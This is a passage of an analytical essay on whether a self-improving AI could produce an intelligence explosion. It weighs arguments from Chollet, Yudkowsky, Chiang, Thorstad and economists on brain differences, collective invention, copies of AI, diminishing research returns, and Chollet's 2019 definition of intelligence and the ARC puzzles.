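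Feynman and Watson make a weak case for Chollet because moderately high scores are so much commoner than extreme ones. If IQs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 180 million of the world's eight billion people have IQs between 130 and 170, and about 12,000 have IQs above 170. Suppose that for every thousand great scientists from the larger group there is one from the smaller. The numbers of scientists here are invented, as an illustration:

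| | IQ 130 to 170 | IQ above 170 |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 180,000,000 | 12,000 |
| Great scientists | 1,000 | 1 |
| Rate per head | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

A person in the smaller group would be 15 times as likely to become a great scientist. But a thousand great scientists would score below 170 for every one above it, so someone who looked only at great scientists' scores might conclude that extreme scores are useless.

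The size of the advantage depends a lot on the assumptions. Chollet estimated that roughly 50,000 people score above 170, which is about right if the standard deviation is 16, as it was on some older tests. The same thousand-to-one ratio would then imply only about a fivefold advantage. Few tests can measure a score of 170, and nobody knows how well the bell curve fits so far from the average. But Chollet's argument requires that there be no advantage, and a list of famous people with moderate scores cannot establish that.

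### How much human brains differ

Yudkowsky thinks all of this is nearly irrelevant to machines, because human brains are so alike. In the MIRI reply, he compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times the usual size or ten thousand times as fast.

He also argues from genetics that it could not have contained complex new machinery. Suppose that a new mental ability needed ten genes and that half the population carried each one. All ten would come together in about one person in a thousand, too rarely for natural selection to favour each gene for its part in the ability. Complex abilities must therefore spread piece by piece, with each piece becoming nearly universal before the next can build on it. This leaves people differing mostly in small adjustments and occasional faults. If this is right,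 we can learn little about a machine with a different design and a thousand times the computing power by comparing Einstein with an average physicist, much as we can learn little about IQ in general from the records of Terman's uniformly gifted men.

That removes Chollet's evidence but doesn't show what a large difference between brains would do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky sought evidence on this in the growth of our ancestors' brains, which roughly tripled in size over about three million years. A larger brain uses more food and makes birth more dangerous. Natural selection should enlarge it only while the benefit of a little more brain outweighs these drawbacks, and brain size should settle where the two balance. Since the size at which they balanced kept rising, Yudkowsky inferred that the benefit of a little more brain was rising too, presumably because the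 brain's "software" was improving and could make better use of it.

The inference assumes that larger brains stayed about as hard to sustain. If meat and cooking made food easier to get and digest, our ancestors could have supported larger brains without gaining more from each addition. Benefit here also means surviving offspring, and a brain that was better at outwitting rivals could leave more offspring without being any better at designing things. Still, three million years of growth make it hard to conclude that larger brains had stopped being useful. The harder question for Yudkowsky is what made them useful, because one answer is that there was more and more to learn from other people.

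### Toddlers, apes and explorers

In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children. The tests about the physical world included following a reward as the experimenter moved it under a cup, judging which of two amounts was larger, and choosing a tool that would work. The social tests included solving a problem after watching someone else do it, and using another person's gaze to find something. On the physical tests the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On the social tests the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes got between 33 and 36 per cent.

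If humans just had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead on both sets of tests. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that an ability to learn from and communicate with others sets young children apart, and that culture then builds their other skills. The primatologist Frans de Waal and three colleagues objected in 2008 that people had run the tests, so only the children were dealing with their own species. This could exaggerate the gap on the social tests, but it does not easily explain why the chimpanzees did as well as the children on the physical ones. The slow development of human brains creates a bigger uncertainty. Older children far surpass apes at physical reasoning too, and the experiment could not show how much of that lead comes from teaching and how much from growth.

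The brain matters even on Herrmann's interpretation. A young chimpanzee raised in a human home hears as much speech as a child does but never learns to hold a conversation. So a difference between brains, perhaps a fairly specific one, let people learn what others had discovered, though the benefits took thousands of generations to build up.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich illustrates how little a human brain can do without inherited knowledge. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived without difficulty. The explorers ate a fern called nardoo, as the local people did, but apparently didn't prepare it the same way. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the local methods made it safe. Both men died, probably in part from the deficiency, even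 though they were eating. They were not stupid, and nobody could have worked out the chemistry on the spot. The Yandruwandha did not know the chemistry either, but their ancestors had probably arrived at a working method through long trial and error.

Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna generalised from cases like this in *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016). They argue that new ideas mostly arise when people recombine existing ones, make lucky mistakes or improve on what they have copied. On this account, an inventor draws on ideas from many other people, and a society's rate of innovation depends on how many minds it connects, how accurately people learn from one another, and how much they differ in what they try.

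The two had tested how much connection with colleagues matters in an experiment published in 2014. Participants tried to recreate a complicated picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then left advice for the next group. Over ten rounds, participants who could learn from five predecessors became much more skilled, while those with only one hardly improved. The evidence from history is less clear. Henrich has argued that after rising seas cut Tasmania off from the mainland, its small population gradually lost techniques such as making bone tools because there were too few experts to copy. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and several archaeologists disputed that population size explains such changes.

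These results fit Hutchins's account of the navigation team, whose skill lay partly in how its members passed numbers to one another. They are also stronger evidence for the dependence claim than anything about octopuses or feral children, because they concern normal adults and invention, which is the thing at issue. They don't show whether the many minds have to be human.

### Does civilisation do the improving?

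In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 New Yorker essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued from the social character of invention that recursive self-improvement happens in civilisation as a whole rather than in any individual. People invent tools such as writing and computers, and later people use those tools to invent others. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply to the essay, mostly agrees with him on this point, though it argues that one mistaken assumption undermines the essay.

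Chiang used a compiler to illustrate the limits of a program working on itself. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a computer can run. If someone writes a compiler that produces faster programs, they can use it to compile itself, and it will then run faster. Compiling it again achieves nothing, because the compiler would produce the same instructions as before. To improve it further, someone has to think of a new technique. The example shows that applying a program to itself need not start an explosion, but Chiang chose an easy case, because a compiler, unlike the machine in Good's argument, cannot think of new techniques.

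Chiang's example from biology is stronger. James Watson and Francis Crick remained active for decades after they discovered the structure of DNA in 1953, yet other people invented the methods for reading DNA and for copying it in quantity. Chiang inferred that artificial versions of the two men, running at a hundred times human speed, would probably not have achieved as much as the world's molecular biologists did. His conclusion seems likely if there were only one copy of each man and the two could not consult anyone else.

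The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think writers on AI risk use "intelligence" loosely when what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Humans have hardly changed biologically since prehistory, but they can now alter the planet's climate, so in effect they are already superintelligent compared with their ancestors. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this gain in power to knowledge and technology rather than biology, and conclude that people can increase it further by using AI as another tool.

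They are right about where the recent gains came from. But a factor that stayed the same cannot explain a change, and we cannot tell from that what would happen if it varied. If a farmer plants the same seed in every field, fertiliser will explain most of the difference in yield, but better seed might still increase the yield. People have had the same sort of brain since the Stone Age, so history since then cannot show what a better brain would achieve. Comparing humans with apes does vary the brain, and in that case biology evidently decided which species would have technology at all.

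Chollet goes further and says that our surroundings, not our brains, are now the bottleneck. He describes a gifted person ten thousand years ago who could not read and had few intellectual challenges, and he sees no sign that today's opportunities exceed what our brains can use. Yudkowsky asks in reply whether technology will be more advanced a century from now. If it will be more advanced, we have not yet taken every opportunity that our surroundings offer. If this is because opportunities appear only one after another, he sees no reason why a more powerful mind should not get through the sequence faster. The history that Chiang, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on does not rule this out, though how much faster such a mind would be depends on how many of the steps consist of thinking.

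### A society of copies

The best answer to Chiang is that civilisation does do the improving, but many fast copies of an AI could make up another civilisation, much like the simulated population in Barak's response to Chollet. Chiang considered a version of this idea. He observed that only one person in several thousand can get a PhD in physics, so one might need several thousand human-level machines to get one physicist. He added that we were a long way from creating even one such machine.

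The calculation about physicists does not account for copying. Once engineers had one program that could do a physicist's work, they could run as many copies as their computers could handle. They could also run ten thousand equivalents each of Watson and Crick, alongside equivalents of the people who later developed ways to read and copy DNA.

By Henrich and Muthukrishna's standards, such a society would have major strengths and one serious weakness. It could connect more minds than any human society, and its members could pass on what they had learned almost without error. But copies of one program would be far more alike than people are, and would tend to make the same mistakes.

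Statistics gives a way to see how much this matters. Suppose that n copies each estimate some quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and a million copies reduce the variance a millionfold. If ρ is 0.1, the variance never falls below a tenth of its original value, so a million copies are no better than ten independent judges, and if ρ is 0.5, they are no better than two.

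The formula applies to pooling opinions, which is only part of what a society does. If a million copies each test a different molecule, their similarity does little harm, because the gain comes from dividing the work. Engineers could also reduce ρ by training copies on different material or starting from several programs, but that would make it harder for each copy to use what another had learned.

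### Kasparov against the World

How much a group achieves also depends on how its members organise themselves. In 1999, for example, Kasparov played a chess game over the internet against the World, a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each side had a day for each move. Four advisers recommended moves, members debated the recommendations in a forum, and the team played the move with the most votes. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

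Yudkowsky took the game as evidence that human minds combine badly, and he blamed the slowness of speech as a link between brains. If a machine's parts could communicate better, it might outdo a whole civilisation without needing anything like that civilisation's thinking capacity.

But the result was close, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. The team played far better than its average member could have, and probably better than any of its four advisers would have alone. One adviser, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, organised much of the analysis and proposed a new move early in the game that caused Kasparov serious difficulty. Votes from people who had not followed the analysis counted as much as hers. Kasparov later said he had been reading the team's public forum, so he knew what his opponents were planning. This particular way of combining minds still lifted a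 crowd of mostly ordinary players nearly to the level of the world champion.

A 2005 chess tournament supports the same conclusion. Teams could include any combination of people and computers, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to a better process for deciding which computer to consult and when to trust it. Such partnerships lost their advantage as chess programs improved, and people can now add little to the strongest programs. Good organisation made up for weaker members only while the members had different strengths.

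In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) base their theory on the importance of organisation. They expect an intelligence explosion, but they think the picture of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong". In their view, every earlier explosion created a new social unit of thought. Language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member understood. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts, for example, did not need to understand what the accounts did for the economy. Evans et al. expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. An agent with a hard problem can already copy itself, give each copy a different part and combine the results.

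Their most unusual evidence comes from inside individual AI systems. Two of the three had worked on a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning often reads like a discussion among several people with different views who question and correct one another. Developers had rewarded such models only for correct answers, not for debate. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, the models did better on hard problems.

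This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but it does not favour an intelligence explosion across many systems over one in a single system, because the whole discussion takes place within one program. If a machine can contain a society of thought, a self-improving machine could contain one too. Yudkowsky had said in the MIRI reply that it makes little difference whether there are a hundred agents or one, provided that together they act like something pursuing a goal. That is reasonable for capability, but the difference matters much more for control, since agents with different owners can check one another and copies that pursue the same goal may not.

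Evans and colleagues' historical argument is weaker than "almost certainly" suggests. Writing and bureaucracy arose among people whose brains were already fully modern, so they are not evidence of what a better brain would have added. For the earlier period, Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups rather than the difficulty of the habitat. But in 2017 the anthropologist Alex DeCasien and two colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Fruit-eaters, which have to find ripe food scattered over a large area, had bigger brains than leaf-eaters.

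A machine society would also need to learn from something besides its own members. Human societies learned much of what they know by trying things in the world, which is presumably how the Yandruwandha learned about nardoo. Ten thousand copies of Burke could not have discovered the enzyme in the fern by discussion alone. They could have saved generations by testing ten thousand ways of preparing the fern at once, but they would still have had to eat the meals and wait several weeks to see who fell ill.

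## Does science, a process that improves itself, grow in a straight line?

If civilisation has been improving its own ability to solve problems, its record is a clue to how fast a self-improving machine might improve. Chollet thinks science is the closest observable thing to such a machine. Scientific discoveries lead to microscopes, computers and the internet, which help scientists make further discoveries. But he argues that scientific progress is linear, even though the number of scientists and the computing power they use have grown exponentially. He first made this argument five years before his essay on the intelligence explosion and supported it with two small mathematical models.

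### A pool of discoveries

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, imagined a new scientific field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has an impact and requires an amount of effort, both random numbers from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact for that effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average of 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Later researchers achieve less because the early ones have already made the important discoveries that take little effort.

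Chollet called this an exponential decrease, which would mean that each researcher achieves a fixed fraction of what the previous one achieved. His own figures don't fit that description, since the second is 39 per cent of the first and the third is 79 per cent of the second. One can estimate what the model really implies by supposing that researchers always take the discoveries with the most impact per point of effort. The first n researchers then achieve a combined impact of about

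816 · √n

This gives 816, 338 and 260 points for the first three researchers, close to Chollet's results. The tenth achieves about 132 points. If impact had kept falling by 21 per cent with each researcher after the third, the tenth would achieve only 49. The formula works for roughly the first 16 researchers. After that the pool runs down, and about fifty researchers exhaust it.

Chollet's conclusion depends on this difference. He argues that progress is linear because exponentially growing effort and exponentially falling impact cancel out. If total knowledge instead grows with the square root of total effort, they do not cancel. Knowledge doubles whenever effort quadruples, so exponentially growing effort produces exponentially growing knowledge, at half the growth rate, until the pool runs low. A larger pool postpones that point in proportion. Chollet notes that if the pool were infinite,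 progress would be proportional to effort.

He also considers the objection that scientists keep opening new fields, as when the invention of the transistor raised the question of what to do with transistors. He treats these new fields as another finite pool that researchers use up in the same way, which only applies the same assumption to whole fields.

### A machine that studies itself

In Chollet's second model, an AI does research on AI and rewrites its own code after each discovery. The more it knows, the faster it makes the next discovery, but each discovery adds only a fixed fraction of what the last one added. Its total knowledge and speed therefore approach ceilings, and progress slows to a halt because new discoveries add almost nothing. Chollet grants that growth could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

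A simple calculation shows how much depends on the fixed fraction. Suppose the machine's knowledge starts at 1, and its first discovery takes a year and adds 1. Research speed is proportional to knowledge, so once knowledge reaches 4, a discovery takes three months. The table shows the machine's knowledge under three assumptions about the value of later discoveries.

| Year | Each worth half the last | The nth worth 1/n | Each worth the same |
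|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 4.25 | 83 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 5.23 | 12,367 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 6.1 | about 272 million |

If each discovery is worth half the last, all of them together add less than 2, so knowledge stays below 3 however fast the machine works. If the nth discovery is worth 1/n, knowledge has no ceiling but grows roughly like the logarithm of time, so doubling the time adds less than one unit. If discoveries keep their value, knowledge grows exponentially.

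Chollet's simulation of human researchers suggests a fourth case. Under its square-root formula, the value of the nth package of discoveries falls roughly as 1/√n. A machine facing that decline would make discoveries in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, and its knowledge would grow in a straight line. By the simulation's numbers, a fixed supply of computing power would sustain this growth until the pool ran low, and a growing supply would speed it up. Chollet, however, had concluded that even straight-line growth would require exponentially growing resources.

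The feedback is the same in all four cases, so feedback alone doesn't determine whether growth explodes or stalls. The outcome depends on how fast discoveries lose value. Chollet said he had no data on this, so he took the rate from a simulation with random numbers. Economists study the same question with growth equations and try to estimate the rate of decline from history.

### What scientists and economists found

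Chollet later added a note to the 2012 essay saying that an article in *The Atlantic* now supplied the data. For the article, published in 2018, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel prizewinning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 people judged 1,370 pairs. The economist Matt Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that physicists gave their highest ratings to discoveries from the 1910s to 1930s, when quantum mechanics was new, and that the ratings broadly decline for later discoveries. In chemistry and medicine, scientists rated discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century higher than those from the first half, with no obvious trend after 1950.

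In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an AI Podcast clip from his interview with Fridman, Chollet described the result as a flat graph in every discipline. That is wrong for physics and only partly right for the other two fields. The survey also stops at the 1980s because, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), only three discoveries made since 1990 had won a prize by then.

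Even a flat graph would not establish linear progress. Respondents picked the more important of two discoveries but did not say how much more important it was. Each field also has only one Nobel prize a year, however many discoveries deserve one, so the survey would miss a rise in the number of major discoveries. Clancy answers part of this by pointing out that the number of scientists and papers grew substantially between 1950 and 1980. Later prizewinners therefore came from a larger pool and should have looked more impressive, but they did not.

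Clancy also reviews other indicators, most of which suggest that a discovery of a given size takes more effort than it used to. For example, Staša Milojević, who studies how science develops, counted the distinct topics in random samples of 10,000 topic phrases from paper titles. The count rose for most of the twentieth century, then levelled off and recently began to fall slightly. This measure doesn't depend on scientists' opinions of their predecessors, but changes in how titles are written can distort it.

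Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results in several parts of the American economy. The *American Economic Review* published the final version in 2020. Their main definition is

research productivity = growth rate of the output / effective number of researchers

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, which Bloom and colleagues treat as steady growth of 35 per cent a year. They measure research effort by dividing the amount spent on research by the wage of a highly educated worker. Because growth stayed steady while research effort rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, research productivity fell eighteenfold, or by 6.8 per cent a year.

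| Field | Period | Research effort multiplied by | Research productivity divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16 | 23 |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 14 | 5 |

The medical rows use clinical trials as the measure of effort and compare them with the years of life saved. The size of the decline depends on how one measures effort. If all publications on cancer count, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2. Other ways of measuring the chip industry's research effort give factors between 8 and 26. Productivity in cancer research also rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. But Bloom and colleagues found a decline in every field they studied, and in more than 85 per cent of a large sample of companies.

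### Thorstad's fish pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad uses findings like these against Good's argument. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish are easy to catch, and the rest live deeper and are harder to fool. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

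Thorstad grants that machines would have some advantages over human researchers, such as an ability to cope with large amounts of existing knowledge. But he says that fishing-out is "a feature of problems, not agents", so even better researchers would face harder problems once the easier ones were solved. He allows that research productivity may hold steady or even rise in a young field. However, he argues that an intelligence explosion needs many rounds of improvement, and that even a small decline in each round adds up to a large one.

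Thorstad is right that the decline in research productivity would apply to machines as well, but whether progress slows also depends on how fast research effort grows. In the chip industry, which both he and Bloom and colleagues use as an example, transistor counts grew exponentially for more than forty years while research productivity fell eighteenfold, because companies increased research effort by about 7 per cent a year. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable, and he may well be right about an industry that depends on human engineers and ever more expensive factories. A self-improving AI would differ because its output includes more and better researchers.

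### Has the economy refuted the straight line?

In his 2017 essay, Chollet extended the claim from science to all self-improving systems, saying that their progress tends to be linear or to level off. Yudkowsky offered the world economy as a counterexample. In the MIRI reply, he largely agrees with Chollet about science in recent decades, but he blames bureaucracy for the linear progress and sees no reason why a single machine would have the same problem. He finds the claim much stranger as a description of the past 10,000 years.

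World GDP, the total output of the world's economies, is a poor measure of ideas because it can grow simply because the population does. Output per person avoids this problem. In the United States, it has grown exponentially since 1870, at a fairly stable percentage rate. This is evidence against Chollet's claim that science progresses in a straight line. But research effort has also increased enormously, which supports his view that steady progress has required ever more resources.

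The best evidence for a straight line comes from Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), which studies total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If American productivity is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was growth of 2.45 per cent at first, but less than 1 per cent by 2019, because the same addition is a smaller share of a larger total. A straight line fitted to the postwar figures up to 1983 predicted the next 36 years much better than an exponential fitted to the same figures. Across 23 countries and 129 years, the exponential model's errors in ten-year forecasts were 30 to 60 per cent larger than the straight line's.

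But Philippon's line changes slope. Using British output per person for the years before 1890, he finds that growth became positive between 1650 and 1700 and steepened around 1830. American productivity steepened again around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. Over a long enough period, a line that keeps bending upwards is hard to tell from a curve. Philippon links the bends to general-purpose technologies, inventions such as electricity that change most industries. If AI is another of these, his model gives no reason to expect the present slope to continue. In his model, output per person also curves upwards between the bends, because higher productivity leads to more investment in machinery and buildings.

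Boaz Barak argues that science is accelerating because of feedback between fields. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build new computers, and computer simulations help physicists. Chollet accepts that this happens but says that the growing difficulty of research cancels it out. Barak describes a mechanism for acceleration but does not measure the result, and Chollet's measurements, including the Nobel survey, do not show how much progress science makes. Deciding who is right would require a unit of scientific progress.

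### A straight line in what units?

Bloom and colleagues count as one "idea" whatever raises output by a given percentage, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is a strange baseline. A chip in 2014 had roughly three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, so doubling the 2014 count would add about three million times as many transistors as doubling the 1971 count did. That doubling takes eighteen times the research effort, so each researcher would add about 165,000 times as many transistors. Chip research therefore became eighteen times less productive if one counts percentage growth, but 165,000 times more productive if one counts transistors added.

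The chess programs raise the same problem, because their ratings rose in a nearly straight line while their computing power grew exponentially. The computer scientist Edward Felten, who described them at Princeton CITP, suggested that designing machines might be like playing chess, so that exponentially better designers would produce only linearly better designs. If a machine's intelligence grew at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current level, after time T it would be about T · log T, which grows barely faster than a straight line.

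This is the same process as in the middle column of the earlier table, where the nth discovery is worth 1/n. The number of discoveries in that column grows like T · log T, and the total knowledge grows like log T. Felten's "intelligence" corresponds to the number of discoveries. Two people who agree about what the machine does could therefore describe its growth differently, as slightly faster than linear if they count discoveries or as logarithmic if they measure knowledge.

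*Singularity Skepticism 3* (Felten, Princeton CITP, 2018) reports a related objection from readers, that a linear rise in Elo might really be an exponential rise in quality. The rise is exponential if quality is measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, but those odds grow more slowly than computing power. If every doubling of computing power adds 50 Elo points, it multiplies the odds by 1.33, so a hundredfold increase in computing power improves them less than sevenfold. Computing power therefore has diminishing returns on both scales, although the rise is a straight line only in Elo.

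Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten's next post, discusses error rates, which have the same ambiguity. If a photo-labelling program halves its error rate every year, from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5, its accuracy rises by less each year and can never pass 100 per cent. But the average number of photographs between errors doubles every year.

Chollet's best-known example outside physics is medicine, where he says progress has been linear on essentially all measures. Bloom and colleagues agree about life expectancy, which has risen by about 1.8 years per decade in the United States. But an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving the risk at every age adds about eight years of life, whatever the initial risk. A linear rise in life expectancy therefore corresponds to an exponential fall in death rates. Years of life are the natural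 measure for a patient, but someone studying how well treatments work might reasonably prefer death rates.

Thorstad is stricter about units. He cites a review by the computer scientist Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. He invites anyone who dislikes those measures to propose better ones. But if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which hardly anyone would believe.

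His challenge is fair. Believers in an explosion cannot pick a scale just because the line on it curves upwards, any more than critics can pick one because the line is straight. A suitable scale, which follows from the hypothesis itself, is how much an improvement speeds up the next one. Chollet's model of the machine uses this scale, since twice the knowledge makes the next discovery take half as long. Elo points, Nobel prizes and years of life would not measure how fast an AI could improve AI, even if everyone agreed on how to graph them.

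### Researchers who can be copied

Human science slows down for several reasons, and not all of them would apply to a machine that can copy itself. On the podcast Chollet named three: researchers have more to learn before they can contribute, larger groups spend more time communicating, and new experiments need more expensive equipment because people have already done the cheap ones. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Ben Jones showing that inventors are now older when they first patent and work in larger teams, which fits the first two reasons. Copying a trained program would remove most of the delay from learning, and programs might exchange results more efficiently than people do, but neither would make equipment such as particle accelerators cheaper.

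Institutions may explain part of the slowdown too. Lifeboat Foundation's *Science Is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck* reproduces Collison and Nielsen's conclusion that science has slowed enormously for each dollar or hour spent, along with their call to look for ways to reverse this. Chollet himself suggested that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear because the scientific community expects linear progress. If he is right, the straight line partly reflects how much people choose to spend, and is little evidence of what would happen if someone spent far more.

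The largest difference between human researchers and AI programs is how fast their numbers can grow. Effort in chip research took about ten years to double, and a human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. A company that doubled its number of computers could run twice as many copies of a program as soon as it switched on the new machines.

The chip figures allow a rough test of whether fishing-out alone would stop such a process. Eighteen times the effort over 21 or 22 doublings means that each doubling required about 14 per cent more research than the last. Yudkowsky's old series, in which the researchers run on the computers they improve, assumed that every doubling took the same amount of thought, and it reached infinity after four years. Adding 14 per cent to the work each time gives

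2 + 1.14 + 0.65 + 0.37 + … ≈ 4.7 years

The decline that Bloom and colleagues measured would therefore delay the infinity by about eight months. This calculation counts only the time spent thinking. Adding a fixed six-month wait for the factory would rule out an infinity altogether. In this example, the wait for the factory limits growth far more than the shortage of good ideas.

Chips may also be an unusually favourable case. Research productivity fell about eighteenfold while transistor counts rose three-million-fold, so each gain in output added relatively little difficulty. Drug research became more than forty times less productive without any comparable gain in the drugs. A society of copied researchers working on such a problem would have to multiply very quickly just to maintain its rate of discovery, and the drugs it found would not help it run more copies.

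## Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency of learning, and its tests

In 2017 Chollet denied that intelligence is a quantity one can raise inside a brain, but two years later he published a formula for it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). He argued that AI researchers had been measuring skill at particular tasks, such as chess, and mistaking it for intelligence. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game. We can't infer the same about Deep Blue, because its engineers gave it the skill. In his view, such a program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof.

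Developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by training it on enormous amounts of data. Chollet imagines a program that stores every situation it has met, along with the right response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would have learned almost nothing it could use elsewhere. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test departs from the training.

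### Two learners with the same skill

In simplified form, each task contributes to a system's intelligence

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

and the system's score is the average over all tasks in the range, weighted by how much we value each one. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that the system might receive. Chollet measures everything except skill against the shortest program that performs the task well enough, which he calls the solution:

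- Priors are the share of the solution's information that the system has at the start.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training. If it fails to absorb a lesson and needs it again, the repeat counts too.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that one can get neither from the system's starting state nor from the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

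The last term is high when the simplest rule that fits the training data fails on the test. Suppose the training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. If the test includes −0.1 and its correct label is also "true", this rule fails, while a more complicated program that stores both training numbers and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds.

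Suppose that the solution to a new game is 1,000 bits long. A quick learner and a slow learner each start with 100 of those bits, and another 500 are in neither their starting state nor the training. Both end up winning equally often. The quick learner needed 400 bits of relevant experience, while the slow learner received 1,900 because it needed many lessons repeated several times.

| | Quick learner | Slow learner |
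|---|---|---|
| Skill | 1 | 1 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Score on this task | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Counting wins would not distinguish the two programs, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is four times as intelligent on this task. A third program whose developers had built in the whole solution would score zero, because it would not need to generalise.

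As with Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, nobody can compute these scores exactly. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests and says that other definitions may be valid for other purposes. He also lists several kinds of efficiency that the formula omits, including efficiency in computing power, time and energy. The omission of time matters for an intelligence explosion, because two systems that need the same experience get the same score even if one turns it into skill in a second and the other takes a year.

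### Where the formula puts intelligence

Once someone has fixed the range of tasks, their weights and the possible courses of training, the score depends only on the system. The 2019 definition therefore returns to Good's assumption that intelligence is a property of the machine itself and varies by degree. Chollet even allowed that machines might exceed humans, writing that there is "no a priori reason" to treat human efficiency as an upper bound, and that a system might also handle a broader range of tasks than humans do.

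Chollet still rejects a single scale for all possible minds. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for life on the savanna, and people have since used them to climb Everest and play basketball, but they are useless in most of the universe. Our minds are specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet concludes that we have to choose a range of tasks before measuring anything, and that for now human tasks are the only sensible choice.

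The 2019 definition fits the 2017 essay better than it first appears, because its score is close to what Chollet there called potential intelligence. The surroundings supply the experience a system learns from. Without experience, even a perfectly efficient learner would acquire no new skill, which is the dependence claim. The constitution claim has no role in the formula, which doesn't specify where a system ends, so one could score a person, a person with a notebook or a whole laboratory.

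The definition also allows a more exact version of Chollet's objection that improving a brain alone gains little. Suppose a research problem needs 50 experiments, one after another, and each takes a year. A learner ten times as efficient might need only five, so a better brain alone would cut the time from 50 years to five. But the next tenfold improvement could not bring the same gain, because the learner would still have to run at least one experiment.

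### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

Chollet published a set of puzzles with the definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle gives about three pairs of grids of coloured squares. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by some rule, such as filling in every closed outline, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer counts only if every square is right. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

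To control for prior knowledge, Chollet tried to use only ideas that psychologists think people have from birth or soon after. These ideas cover objects that hold together and persist, things that pursue goals, and basic number and geometry. The puzzles contain no words, or even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

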